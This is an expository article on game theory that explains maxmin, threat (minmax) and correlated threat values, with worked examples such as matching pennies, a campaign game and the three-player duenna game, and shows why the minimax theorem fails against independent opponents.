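# Maxmin and threat values in games with more than two players

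## Two-player zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

Two values describe how well a player can do when all the other players are hostile. The maxmin value is the largest average payoff the player can guarantee with one strategy, whatever the others do. The threat value, also called the minmax value, is the lowest average payoff to which the others can hold the player if each of them randomises separately and the player, knowing the probabilities they use, chooses the best reply. The two values are always equal in two-player games. With three or more players, the threat value can be higher, and the others may then need to coordinate their random choices in secret to push the player down to the maxmin value. The two-player result dates from 1928 and is the basis for the rest of the theory.

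### Games, strategies and equilibria

The simplest kind of game has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. All players choose at once. The payoffs are measured in utility, so each player cares only about their average payoff. This is not generally true of money. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) point out in their textbook *Multiagent Systems* that most people would take a sure payment of nearly a million over an even chance of two million or nothing. Payoffs in utility already account for that reluctance to take risks.

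In the game of matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. If the faces match, player 1 takes both coins, and otherwise player 2 takes them. Call player 1 the target, meaning the player whose payoff is at issue, and player 2 the opponent. The target's payoffs are:

| | Opponent: heads | Opponent: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Target: heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Target: tails** | −1 | 1 |

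The opponent's payoff in each cell is the negative of the target's, so one number per cell is enough to give both payoffs. A two-player game with this property is called zero-sum.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own actions, and a pure strategy is the special case of playing one action for certain. If the target shows heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the probability of each cell of the table is the product of the two players' probabilities for the actions in that cell. Weighting the four payoffs by these products gives the target's expected payoff, (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

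A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because the loser could always win by showing the other face. At p = q = 1/2 both factors in the formula are zero, so neither player can change the expected payoff alone, and this is the game's only equilibrium. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game, with any number of players, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

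### Why the order of commitment does not matter

John von Neumann reached his theorem by asking what would happen if one player knew the other's choice in advance, as Kjeldsen (2001) describes in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*. Suppose, against the rules, that the opponent knows the target's action before choosing. The target should then pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad, and receives the maximum, over the target's actions, of the minimum payoff over the opponent's actions. If instead the target knows the opponent's action first, the target receives the minimum, over the opponent's actions, of the maximum payoff over the target's actions. In matching pennies with pure strategies, these two amounts are −1 and +1, the lowest and highest payoffs in the game.

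Von Neumann's remedy was to let each player choose probabilities and draw the action from an urn, so that a spy could learn the probabilities but not the draw. If the target commits to showing heads with probability p, an opponent who knows p can hold the target's expected payoff to −|2p − 1|, which is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 0. If the opponent commits to q, a target who knows q can get |2q − 1|, which is lowest at q = 1/2. That minimum is also 0, so the gap between the two values disappears.

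In *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), von Neumann proved that this happens in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Write u(x, y) for the target's expected payoff when the target plays the mixed strategy x and the opponent plays y. Then

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

On the left the target commits first and the opponent replies, which gives the target's maxmin value. On the right the opponent commits first and the target replies, which gives the threat value. The easy half of the theorem, which holds in any game, is that the left side cannot exceed the right. This is because a maxmin strategy guarantees the target at least the left-hand value against every y, including the one the opponent commits to. The hard half is that seeing the other side's probabilities before replying gives no advantage. Émile Borel had proved the result for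 games with five actions on each side and thought it false for larger ones, according to Roth's lecture slides *Zero Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (2026).

Roth's own example is a game whose solution is harder to guess than that of matching pennies. Two candidates each choose a campaign theme, and the entries are the target's payoffs:

| | Opponent: morality | Opponent: tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
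| **Target: economy** | 3 | −1 |
| **Target: society** | −2 | 1 |

If the target commits first to an even mix, it earns 1/2 against morality and 0 against tax cuts, so the opponent chooses tax cuts and the target gets 0. The target does better with a mix that makes the opponent's two replies equally good. If it plays the economy with probability p, it earns 5p − 2 against morality and 1 − 2p against tax cuts. These are equal at p = 3/7, where the target gets 1/7 whichever theme the opponent picks. If the opponent commits first and plays morality with probability q, the target's two replies earn 4q − 1 and 1 − 3q. These are equal at q = 2/7, and the target again gets 1/7.

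### The proof by linear programming

A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The target's problem in the campaign game is of this kind. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of economy and society, and let v be the payoff the target wants to guarantee:

- maximise v
- subject to 3x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ v (the opponent plays morality)
- and −x₁ + x₂ ≥ v (the opponent plays tax cuts)
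- with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither probability negative.

One constraint for each of the opponent's pure strategies is enough. The payoff against a mixed reply is a weighted average of the payoffs against the pure ones, so it can never fall below the lowest of them. The opponent's problem, with probabilities y₁ and y₂ for morality and tax cuts and a cap w on what the target can earn, is:

- minimise w
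- subject to 3y₁ − y₂ ≤ w (the target plays economy)
- and −2y₁ + y₂ ≤ w (the target plays society)
- with y₁ + y₂ = 1 and neither probability negative.

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, in which each constraint of the original becomes a variable, and these two programs are duals of each other. To see how they constrain one another, take any x and v that satisfy the target's constraints and any y and w that satisfy the opponent's. Multiply the target's constraint for morality by y₁ and the one for tax cuts by y₂, add them, and regroup:

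v ≤ y₁(3x₁ − 2x₂) + y₂(−x₁ + x₂) = x₁(3y₁ − y₂) + x₂(−2y₁ + y₂) ≤ w.

The expressions in the middle are both u(x, y), so no payoff the target can guarantee exceeds a cap the opponent can enforce. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, the best v and the best w are equal if both programs have solutions that satisfy their constraints. Such solutions always exist here, since any mixed strategy satisfies the constraints if v is low enough or w is high enough. The best v is the maxmin value and the best w is the threat value, so this proves the minimax theorem. The same steps work for a table of any size. In the campaign game, x = (3/7, 4/7) guarantees v = 1/7 and y = (2/7, 5/7) enforces w = 1/7. Because these values are equal, both strategies are optimal, which can be checked without solving either program.

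Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, calls deriving the minimax theorem from linear programming duality the standard approach, but von Neumann did not use it in 1928. Kjeldsen found no system of linear inequalities in von Neumann's 1928 paper, and dates his first printed remark on the connection to 1937. Duality for linear programs came later still. Farina (2024), in *Setting and equilibria*, reproduces George Dantzig's account of meeting von Neumann in October 1947, while Dantzig was developing linear programming. By that account, Dantzig described his problem and von Neumann gave him an impromptu lecture on the theory for an hour and a half.

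A proof that relies on strong duality leaves much of the argument inside the duality theorem. Von Stengel prefers a half-page proof by Lynn Loomis, which also shows more clearly what the minimax theorem depends on. The proof is by induction on the number of actions. Let v be the maxmin value and w the threat value, with x and y the strategies that achieve them, so that v ≤ u(x, y) ≤ w. If both inequalities are equalities, then v = w and the theorem holds. Otherwise, suppose that one of the target's actions, k, earns strictly less than w against y. (The other case, in which an opponent's action gives the target strictly more than v against x, is symmetric.) Deleting k leaves a smaller game, which has a value z by induction, and the opponent has a strategy y′ that holds all the target's remaining actions to z or less. Losing an action cannot help the target, so z ≤ v.

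Suppose z were less than w. The opponent could then play y most of the time and y′ with a small probability ε. Against this mixture, the remaining actions earn at most (1 − ε)w + εz, which is below w. Action k earns less than w against y, so it also earns less than w against the mixture if ε is small enough. Every action would then earn less than w, which contradicts the definition of w as the lowest cap possible. Hence z = w, and since z ≤ v ≤ w, the maxmin value and the threat value are equal.

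The contradiction depends on two facts. First, the opponent's set of mixed strategies is convex, so a weighted average of any two of them is also a strategy the opponent can play. Second, the target's payoff is linear in the opponent's strategy, so the payoff against a weighted average of y and y′ is the same weighted average of the payoffs against y and y′. Von Neumann's own proof assumed a little less than linearity. According to Kjeldsen, it required only that the payoff function be continuous and that, whenever two of the opponent's strategies each hold the target to some level, every weighted average of them does so too, with the mirror condition for the target. The opponent must still be able to play these averages, and two opponents who randomise independently cannot always do so.

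### What the theorem gives each player

The common number is the value of the game, which is 0 in matching pennies and 1/7 in the campaign game. Farina proves that every equilibrium gives the target exactly this payoff. In an equilibrium, the target earns the most possible against the opponent's strategy, so the payoff is at least the threat value. The opponent concedes the least possible against the target's strategy, so the payoff is at most the maxmin value. The two bounds are equal by the minimax theorem, so the payoff must equal the value of the game. It follows that each player's equilibrium strategy is a maxmin strategy for that player's own payoff.

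An equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees the target at least the value in expectation against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. Another strategy may earn more against an opponent who plays badly. In matching pennies, for example, the even mix earns 0 on average against someone who always shows heads, while always showing heads would earn 1 every time. Kjeldsen notes that critics have found the solution too defensive for this reason.

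Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. If a zero-sum game has several equilibria, the target can take a strategy from one and the opponent a strategy from another, and the pair is again an equilibrium. The target's strategy guarantees the target at least the value, and the opponent's strategy holds the target to at most the value, so neither gains by deviating. The players therefore never have to agree on which equilibrium to play. Nash made interchangeability part of his definition of a solvable game, and noted that two-person zero-sum games always have this property. Many other games do not. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a road without traffic rules are in equilibrium if both keep left or if both keep right, but they will collide if each follows a different equilibrium.

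The players can compute their optimal strategies and the value of the game by linear programming. The target's program has one variable for each of the target's actions, plus v, and one constraint for each of the opponent's actions, and any standard solver can handle it. Farina adds that an efficient procedure converts any linear program into a two-player zero-sum game, so solving the two kinds of problem is computationally equivalent.

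### Two players whose interests are not opposed

In a two-player game, the target's maxmin value equals their threat value even when the game is not zero-sum. Both values depend only on the target's payoff function, so replacing the opponent's payoffs with the negatives of the target's changes neither value. The resulting game is zero-sum, so the minimax theorem applies.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example is a couple choosing between two films. The wife gets 2 if both go to her favourite, 1 if both go to his, and 0 if they go to different films. The husband gets 1, 2 and 0 in the same cases. If she goes to her favourite with probability 1/3, she expects 2/3 whichever film he attends, and no strategy guarantees her more. If he goes to her favourite with probability 1/3, she expects 2/3 whichever film she attends, and no strategy of his can hold her to less. Her maxmin value and her threat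 value are therefore both 2/3. The husband may not want to hold her to 2/3, but the threat value measures how hard one player can punish another, ignoring the punisher's own payoff. It becomes important when the same people play repeatedly.

The minimax theorem's other guarantees can fail in two-player games that are not zero-sum. The film game has no single value, because its three equilibria pay the wife 2, 1 and 2/3. In the equilibrium that pays her 2/3, she goes to her favourite with probability 2/3, but if the husband always attended his own favourite, she would expect only 1/3. A different strategy guarantees her 2/3. The maxmin value still equals the threat value in every two-player game, but with three or more players it is only guaranteed to be at most the threat value.

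## The maxmin value, the threat value and the effect of coordination

The lowest payoff that several opponents can force on a player depends on how they randomise as well as on the payoff table. Let player 1 be the target and players 2 to n the opponents. The opponents use independent strategies if each draws an action separately, so that the probability of any combination of their actions is the product of the individual probabilities. They use a correlated strategy if they draw a whole combination from a single distribution, which need not be a product. For example, two opponents might play (A, A) or (B, B), each with probability 1/2. Each opponent then plays A half the time, but independent draws with the same frequencies would give probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations, including (A, B) and (B, A).

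### Three definitions

Write x for a mixed strategy of the target, a₁ to aₙ for the players' actions, and u for the target's expected payoff. The maxmin value is

max over x of min over a₂, …, aₙ of u(x, a₂, …, aₙ).

Here the target commits first. The opponents know the probabilities in x, but not the action the target will draw, and they choose the combination of actions that hurts the target most. The formula lists only their pure actions because randomising cannot help them once the target has committed, as in a two-player game. They gain nothing by hiding their choice, so a shared secret would not help them either.

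The threat value reverses the order. If opponent j uses the mixed strategy yⱼ, it is

min over y₂, …, yₙ of max over a₁ of u(a₁, y₂, …, yₙ).

Each opponent first commits to a separate mixed strategy. The target knows the probabilities but not the actions drawn, and picks a best reply.

The correlated threat value keeps this order but lets the opponents choose any correlated strategy c:

min over c of max over a₁ of u(a₁, c).

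The target knows the distribution c, including how the opponents' actions depend on each other, but does not see which combination they draw. The opponents therefore need a shared source of randomness that the target cannot observe.

### The duenna game

Gossner and Hörner (2006), in *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to…*, illustrate the difference with a story about two lovers and a chaperone, or duenna. The lovers hope to meet either on a garden bridge or at a woodcutter's cottage. The duenna prevents them from communicating and goes to one of the two places herself. The lovers succeed only if they choose the same place and she chooses the other. The duenna is the target, and she gets 1 if she wins and 0 if the lovers meet:

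| | Both lovers at the bridge | Both lovers at the cottage | Lovers in different places |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duenna: bridge** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Duenna: cottage** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To find the maxmin value, suppose the duenna goes to the bridge with probability r. She wins with probability r if both lovers go to the bridge, with probability 1 − r if both go to the cottage, and for certain if they separate. Lovers who know r will both go to the place she is less likely to visit, so her probability of winning is the smaller of r and 1 − r. This is largest at r = 1/2, so her maxmin value is 1/2.

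For the threat value, suppose one lover goes to the bridge with probability p and the other, independently, with probability q. If the duenna goes to the cottage, they meet with probability pq. If she goes to the bridge, they meet with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). She knows p and q and chooses the place that makes a meeting less likely, so the lovers want the smaller of these two numbers to be as large as possible. Multiplying the two numbers gives

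pq × (1 − p)(1 − q) = p(1 − p) × q(1 − q).

The product of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) is at most 1/16, because it equals p(1 − p) times q(1 − q) and neither of these can exceed 1/4. So pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) cannot both exceed 1/4, and the lovers meet with probability at most 1/4 against a duenna who replies optimally. They reach 1/4 only when p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) both equal 1/4, so each lover must toss a fair coin. The duenna's threat value is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

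If the lovers share a coin that she cannot see, they can both go to the bridge on heads and to the cottage on tails. Wherever she goes, they are at the other place half the time, so she wins with probability 1/2. No correlated strategy can hold her below 1/2, because she can toss her own coin and win at least half the time whatever they do. Her correlated threat value is therefore 1/2, the same as her maxmin value.

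Each lover visits the bridge half the time whether they toss separate coins or share one. Sharing a coin changes only how often they choose the same place. A duenna who tosses a fair coin wins half the time when the lovers are together and always when they are apart, so her payoff is 1/2 plus half the probability that they choose different places. With separate coins that probability is 1/2, which gives her 3/4. Independent lovers can be sure of choosing the same place only if neither randomises, but then a duenna who knows their strategies will be there too. With a shared secret coin, they always choose the same place and she cannot predict which.

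Partial coordination gives values in between. Suppose the lovers act on a shared coin with probability λ and on separate coins otherwise. They are both at the bridge with probability λ/2 + (1 − λ)/4, and both at the cottage with the same probability, so the duenna wins with probability (3 − λ)/4. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, measure such coordination by mutual information, the amount that one opponent's action reveals about the other's. It is 0 bits for separate fair coins and 1 bit for a shared one. At λ = 1/2 it is only about 0.19 bits, but the duenna's payoff is 5/8, halfway between 3/4 and 1/2.

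### The order of the values

In every finite game,

maxmin value = correlated threat value ≤ threat value ≤ the target's payoff in any Nash equilibrium.

To prove the equality, replace all the opponents with a single player whose actions are the combinations (a₂, …, aₙ). In the duenna game this merged player has four actions, one for each way of placing the two lovers. The target's payoffs do not change, and the merged player's mixed strategies are exactly the opponents' correlated strategies. The result is a two-player game, so by the minimax theorem

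max over x of min over c of u(x, c) = min over c of max over x of u(x, c).

The right-hand side is the correlated threat value, because at least one of the target's best replies is always a pure action. The left-hand side is the maxmin value, because a single combination of the opponents' actions always achieves the minimum over c. This argument does not work for independent opponents, because averaging two combinations of independent strategies usually produces a correlated strategy.

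The first inequality holds because independent strategies are a special case of correlated ones. Opponents who must randomise separately choose from a smaller set, and the minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower.

In some games, the threat value equals the maxmin value. *Values for strategic games in which players cooperate* (Carpente, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with three players who each choose α or β. Every player gets 1 if an even number of them choose β, and 0 otherwise. Any player can make the number even with probability 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, whatever the others do. The target can therefore guarantee 1/2, and either opponent alone can hold the target to 1/2. Both values are 1/2, and a shared coin would not help the opponents.

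Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, work out when the gap appears in the smallest interesting class of games, those with three players, two actions for the target, and payoffs of 0 or 1:

- If one of the target's actions always pays 1, both values are 1.
- If some combination of the opponents' actions pays 0 against both of the target's actions, and neither of those actions is safe in this way, both values are 0.
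- In every other game the maxmin value is 1/2. The threat value is also 1/2 if one opponent has an action that lets the other play matching pennies against the target.
- If neither opponent has such an action, the threat value is 3/4. The opponents can then hurt the target only by both aiming at the same one of the target's two actions, as the lovers must both choose the same place.

In this class, the threat value therefore exceeds the maxmin value by exactly 1/4 or not at all.

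The classification also solves a problem in *Assignment #3* (2023) from a course at the University of British Columbia. Player 1 chooses T or B, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses U or D. Player 3 gets −2 if the choices are T, R and U or B, L and D, and 0 otherwise. Students have to show that player 3's maxmin value is below the minmax value, with a hint that the minmax value is hard to calculate. From player 3's side, this is the duenna game with new labels. T and R stand for the lovers' visits to the bridge, B and L for their visits to the cottage, and U and D for the duenna's choices of cottage and bridge. A win is worth 0 instead of 1, and a loss −2 instead of 0. Player 3's maxmin value is therefore −1 and the threat value is −1/2.

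The last inequality in the chain holds for the same reason as in two-player games. In a Nash equilibrium the target plays a best reply to the opponents' independent strategies. The threat value is the lowest payoff that independent opponents can force on a target who plays a best reply, so the equilibrium payoff cannot be lower. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) applies this reasoning to games in which all players have the same role and the payoffs sum to zero. Such a game has an equilibrium in which everyone plays the same mixed strategy and has an expected payoff of 0. The others can hold any one player to 0 by playing their equilibrium strategies, and may be able to push that player below 0 with different strategies, even without a shared source of randomness.

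An equilibrium can pay the target strictly more than the threat value, as in the duenna game. Gossner and Hörner call the profile in which all three players toss fair coins the game's unique equilibrium, and it pays the duenna 3/4. But the game has two others, in which all three players go to the bridge or all three go to the cottage. The duenna then always wins, which gives her a payoff of 1, so she has no reason to move. Neither lover can gain by moving alone, because the two would then be in different places.

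### What a player can guarantee

A player is guaranteed the maxmin value even if the opponents coordinate, because its definition already allows for the worst combination of their actions. Coordination can, however, remove the difference between the threat value and the maxmin value, which is 1/4 in the duenna game.

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, describe the minmax payoff, or threat value, as a "bottom line" that any player can guarantee. With three or more players, this is true only if the player correctly foresees the opponents' mixed strategies and plays a best reply to them, a condition that Gossner and Hörner state explicitly. Borgs and colleagues define the value by the usual formula, so their theorems do not depend on the wording.

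In the duenna game, no strategy guarantees the duenna more than 1/2, even against lovers who cannot coordinate their random choices. Both lovers can go to whichever of the bridge and the cottage she is less likely to choose, and neither has to randomise to do this. The threat value of 3/4 is the least she gets if she knows p and q and replies optimally.

Her payoff can fall below this floor if she is wrong about the lovers. Suppose she expects each of them to go to the bridge with probability 0.6. Her best reply is to go to the bridge, where she loses only if both lovers go to the cottage, which she expects to happen with probability 0.16. If each in fact goes to the cottage with probability 0.6, both do so with probability 0.36, and she wins with probability 0.64. If both are certain to go to the cottage, she always loses. If she had tossed a fair coin instead, she would have won with probability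 0.74 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

The two values also differ in how much a player has to know. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that a player needs to know only their own payoffs to find a maxmin strategy. To be sure of the threat value, the target also has to know how the opponents will play. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so the threat value is a lower bound on equilibrium payoffs. In repeated games, how much the target can foresee depends on what each player observes.

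Hargreaves Heap and Seven also distinguish the payoff a maxmin strategy guarantees from the payoff it actually earns, which may be higher. The duenna's coin toss guarantees her 1/2, but it earns 3/4 when the lovers toss separate coins. When they share a coin, it earns exactly 1/2, and no other strategy would earn her more.

### Other names for these values

Authors use several names for these three quantities, and some of the names have more than one meaning. Hansen and colleagues call the maxmin value the security value and the threat value the minmax value, while Hargreaves Heap and Seven call the maxmin value the security level. Gossner and Hörner call the correlated threat value the correlated minmax payoff. Carpente and colleagues use "lower value" for the maxmin value in both mixed and pure strategies, though the pure-strategy value can be smaller. In the duenna game, the pure-strategy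 value is 0, because the lovers can evade her if they know where she will be.

Bavly and Peretz use "punishment level" for the individually rational level, which is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player in the game being played. In a game played once by independent opponents, this is the threat value. In a repeated game, it can be lower than the threat value of the game being repeated, because the punishers may find a way to coordinate over time.

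Borgs and colleagues use "threat point" for the list of the players' threat values. It need not correspond to any possible outcome of the game, because the strategies that minimize one player's payoff may benefit another. In the duenna game, suppose each lover's payoff is the probability that they meet. The duenna and one lover can hold the other lover to 0 by both going to the bridge, so each lover's threat value is 0. The duenna's is 3/4, so the threat point is (0, 0, 3/4). But whenever she wins with probability 3/4, the lovers meet with probability 1/4, so no outcome gives the three players these payoffs.

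The labels also change when an author takes the opponents' point of view. In *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026), two teammates and a player called the Devil each say heads or tails, and the team wins only if all three say the same thing. If the Devil commits first, the teammates can both say whatever the Devil is more likely to say, and they win with probability at least 1/2. If the teammates commit first and randomise independently, they can guarantee a win probability of only 1/4. Brice and colleagues call 1/4 the max min value and 1/2 the min max value, because they measure the team's payoff. The Devil's own maxmin value is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and its threat value is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, the same as the duenna's. Bavly and Peretz give −1/4 and −1/2 for the threat value and the correlated threat value, because their target gets 0 for a win and −1 for a loss. They call their game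 three-person matching pennies, a name that Gossner and Hörner avoid because it also refers to a different game.

### Threats in bargaining

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, uses the word "threat" in a different sense. Two players negotiate over how to cooperate, and each first announces a threat, a strategy to carry out if the talks fail. The payoffs from carrying out both threats are the disagreement point. The players then choose the best joint plan and share the gains over that point. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give a formula, due to Lloyd Shapley, for games in which the players can transfer payoffs. Let s be the largest total payoff in any cell of the table, and let d be the value of the zero-sum game in which player 1 receives player 1's original payoff minus player 2's. Player 1 then receives (s + d)/2 and player 2 receives (s − d)/2.

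Their example shows how different the result can be from a comparison of threat values. In each cell, player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Each player can guarantee 0 and no more. Since there are only two players, each can also hold the other to 0, so their threat values are equal. Whichever column player 2 chooses, player 1 finishes 1 ahead by playing top and 1 behind by playing bottom, so the value of the game of differences is d = 1. The largest total payoff is 3, and Nash's solution gives 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, whereas an equal split would give each 1.5.

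Player 1's best threat in bargaining is to play top for certain, but player 2 could then reply with left and get 1. To hold player 2 to the threat value of 0, player 1 must play top and bottom with equal probability. The strategies differ because the best bargaining threat depends on how much payoff the player making it loses, and the threat value does not depend on that loss.

Kohlberg and Neyman's examples with a "spoiler" show how a penalty for carrying out a threat affects the division of payoffs. Four players each get 1 if player 1 approves a project. If player 1 refuses, the others get 0 and player 1 gets −c, where c is the penalty. The threat value of each of the other players is 0 whatever c is, because player 1 can always refuse. In Kohlberg and Neyman's extension of Nash's solution to more players, player 1's share of the total of 4 is 3/2 − c/4 as long as c is at most 2. Player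 1 therefore gets 3/2 if there is no penalty, and 1, the same as everyone else, if c = 2.

### The worth of a coalition

The third idea that resembles the threat value comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They assign a worth to every coalition, meaning any group of players who act together. Carpente and colleagues explain that this worth is the value of a two-player zero-sum game between the coalition, which tries to maximise the sum of its members' payoffs, and everyone else, who try to minimise it. Each side can use any correlated strategy, which is a probability distribution over its members' joint actions. Carpente and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption".

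The worth of a one-player coalition is the player's maxmin value, which the player can guarantee without assuming anything about the others. In the duenna game, the duenna's worth is 1/2 whether or not the lovers can coordinate.

For a coalition of two or more players, the assumption matters because its members may need to randomise jointly to secure their worth. Suppose a meeting is worth 1 to the lovers together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition makes their coalition worth 1/2, which they can secure only with a shared coin that the duenna cannot see. Carpente and colleagues propose an alternative for situations in which mixed strategies are implausible. Each side uses only pure strategies, and the coalition commits first. The lovers' coalition is then worth 0, because the duenna knows which place they have chosen and can go there. Neither definition gives 1/4, the amount the lovers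 can secure by tossing separate coins.

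## Why the minimax theorem fails against two independent opponents

The duenna's maxmin value is 1/2, but lovers who toss separate coins can hold her only to 3/4. The proof of the minimax theorem must therefore use something that two independent opponents lack. Write v for the target's maxmin value. The argument that opponents who commit first can hold the target to v has three steps:

1. Whatever mixed strategy the target commits to, some combination of the opponents' actions holds the target to v or less.
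2. Some weighted average of these combinations holds every strategy of the target to v or less.
3. The opponents can play that weighted average.

Step 1 is the definition of the maxmin value.

Step 2 follows from linear programming duality, however many opponents there are. The duenna goes to the bridge with probability r, and she chooses r to maximise v subject to r ≥ v (both lovers at the bridge), 1 − r ≥ v (both at the cottage) and 1 ≥ v (lovers apart). The dual program puts a weight on each combination of the lovers' actions, and its solution is 1/2 on "both at the bridge", 1/2 on "both at the cottage" and 0 on the rest. These weights form a probability distribution over combinations, but no constraint requires them to be a product of two individual distributions.

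Step 3 fails because the lovers would need a shared coin to play their weighted average of actions, and they have only separate ones. A single opponent can play any weighted average of its actions as a mixed strategy.

### Averaging two independent strategies

The two lovers go to the bridge with probabilities p and q. "Both at the bridge" (p = q = 1) and "both at the cottage" (p = q = 0) are independent strategies. The equal mixture of the two is the shared coin, which is not a product of two individual distributions, so the set of independent strategies is not convex.

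The same happens with most other pairs of independent strategies. Suppose the lovers use the probabilities (p, q) with weight λ and (p′, q′) with weight 1 − λ. The probability that both are at the bridge then differs from the product of their individual probabilities by

λ(1 − λ)(p − p′)(q − q′).

A weighted average of two independent strategies, with both weights positive, is independent only if p = p′ or q = q′, that is, if at least one lover behaves the same way in both.

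Averaging the numbers p and q always gives an independent strategy, but it is a different one:

| Lovers' strategy | Both at the bridge | Both at the cottage | Duenna's best-reply payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = q = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p = q = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the two joint distributions (shared coin) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average of the probabilities, p = q = 1/2 (separate coins) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

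Loomis's proof requires the opponents' strategies to form a convex set and the target's payoff to be linear on that set. With independent opponents, either condition can hold, but not both. If we describe the lovers' strategies by joint distributions, the duenna's payoff is linear but the set is not convex. If we describe them by pairs (p, q), the set is a square, which is convex, but the payoff is not linear.

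Replacing linearity with a weaker condition does not help. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) uses Sion's 1958 minimax theorem, which requires a continuity condition and strategy sets that are compact (closed and bounded, in a finite game) and convex for both sides. For any strategy of the target and any payoff level, the opponents' strategies that hold the target to that level or below must also form a convex set, and a mirror condition applies to the target. Against a duenna who tosses a fair coin, only the pairs (1, 1) and (0, 0) hold her to 1/2. At the midpoint between them she gets 3/4, so the set is not convex and the condition fails.

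A shared source of randomness restores convexity. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022) use this in *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* to prove that an equilibrium exists between two teams if each team has such a source. They have to prove compactness separately because, although it is automatic in finite games, it can fail when players act on private observations from infinite sets.

### The target's best-reply payoff is convex

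Let W(c) be the payoff from the target's best reply to a correlated strategy c. Suppose c is a weighted average λc′ + (1 − λ)c″, and let a be the target's best reply to c. The payoff from any fixed action is linear in the joint distribution, so

W(c) = λu(a, c′) + (1 − λ)u(a, c″) ≤ λW(c′) + (1 − λ)W(c″).

The inequality holds because a need not be the best reply to c′ or to c″. It means that W is a convex function.

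The left-hand side is what the target gets when the opponents choose between c′ and c″ in secret. The right-hand side is what the target gets on average after learning which of the two they chose. Secrecy therefore never hurts the opponents. A shared coin that the target can see never helps them, because the target then gets the average of W(c′) and W(c″), and the opponents could do at least as well by always using whichever strategy has the lower W. Brice and colleagues use a similar argument to justify leaving out dice that the Devil can read.

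Every correlated strategy is a weighted average of pure combinations, and every pure combination is an independent strategy in which nobody randomises. The correlated strategies are therefore the convex hull of the independent ones, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them. The threat value is the minimum of W over the independent strategies, and the correlated threat value is its minimum over the hull. The gap between the threat value and the maxmin value is how much further the opponents can lower W by choosing from this larger set.

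Correlation does not help opponents who reply to the target's strategy, because the target's payoff is then linear in c, and a linear function has the same minimum over independent and correlated mixtures. When the opponents commit first, they minimise W, the target's payoff from a best reply, which is linear only as long as the same reply stays best. The duenna's best reply to "both at the bridge" is the bridge, and her best reply to "both at the cottage" is the cottage. Neither reply does well against an even mixture of the two, so the mixture lowers her payoff from 1 to 1/2.

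In the duenna game, let s be the probability that both lovers are at the bridge and t the probability that both are at the cottage. The duenna's best-reply payoff is then 1 minus the smaller of s and t. Lovers with a shared coin can reach every point of the triangle s + t ≤ 1. For independent lovers, s = pq and t = (1 − p)(1 − q), so they can reach exactly the points with √s + √t ≤ 1. The edge of this smaller region curves inward from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and passes through (1/4, 1/4), where the duenna gets 3/4. The triangle's edge is straight and passes through (1/2, 1/2), where she gets 1/2. If she commits first, the lovers need only the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), which belong to both regions.

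### Linear in each strategy, but not in both together

The duenna's payoff is linear in p when q is fixed, and linear in q when p is fixed. This is not enough for the minimax theorem, because the lovers' strategy is the pair (p, q). The payoff contains the product pq, so it is not linear in the pair.

Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, makes the effect of the product visible in an equivalent game. If the duenna tosses a fair coin, the lovers meet with probability

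1/4 + (p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

If one lover tosses a fair coin, the second term is zero and the other lover's choice makes no difference. If both favor the same place, the probability rises, and it reaches 1/2 when both are certain to go there. The lovers can therefore gain by changing their strategies together even when neither gains by changing alone.

Linearity in each strategy is still enough for a weaker theorem. Building on a 1997 result by von Stengel and Daphne Koller, Iimura lets only one opponent at a time depart from the independent strategies that hold the target to the threat value. The target then has a single mixed strategy that guarantees the threat value against every such departure, so the order of commitment no longer matters. In the duenna game, this strategy is the fair coin, which gives her 3/4 as long as at least one lover keeps tossing a fair coin.

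The proof uses small changes. Write p = 1/2 + α and q = 1/2 + β. The lovers meet with probability

- 1/4 + (α + β)/2 + αβ if the duenna is at the cottage
- 1/4 − (α + β)/2 + αβ if she is at the bridge.

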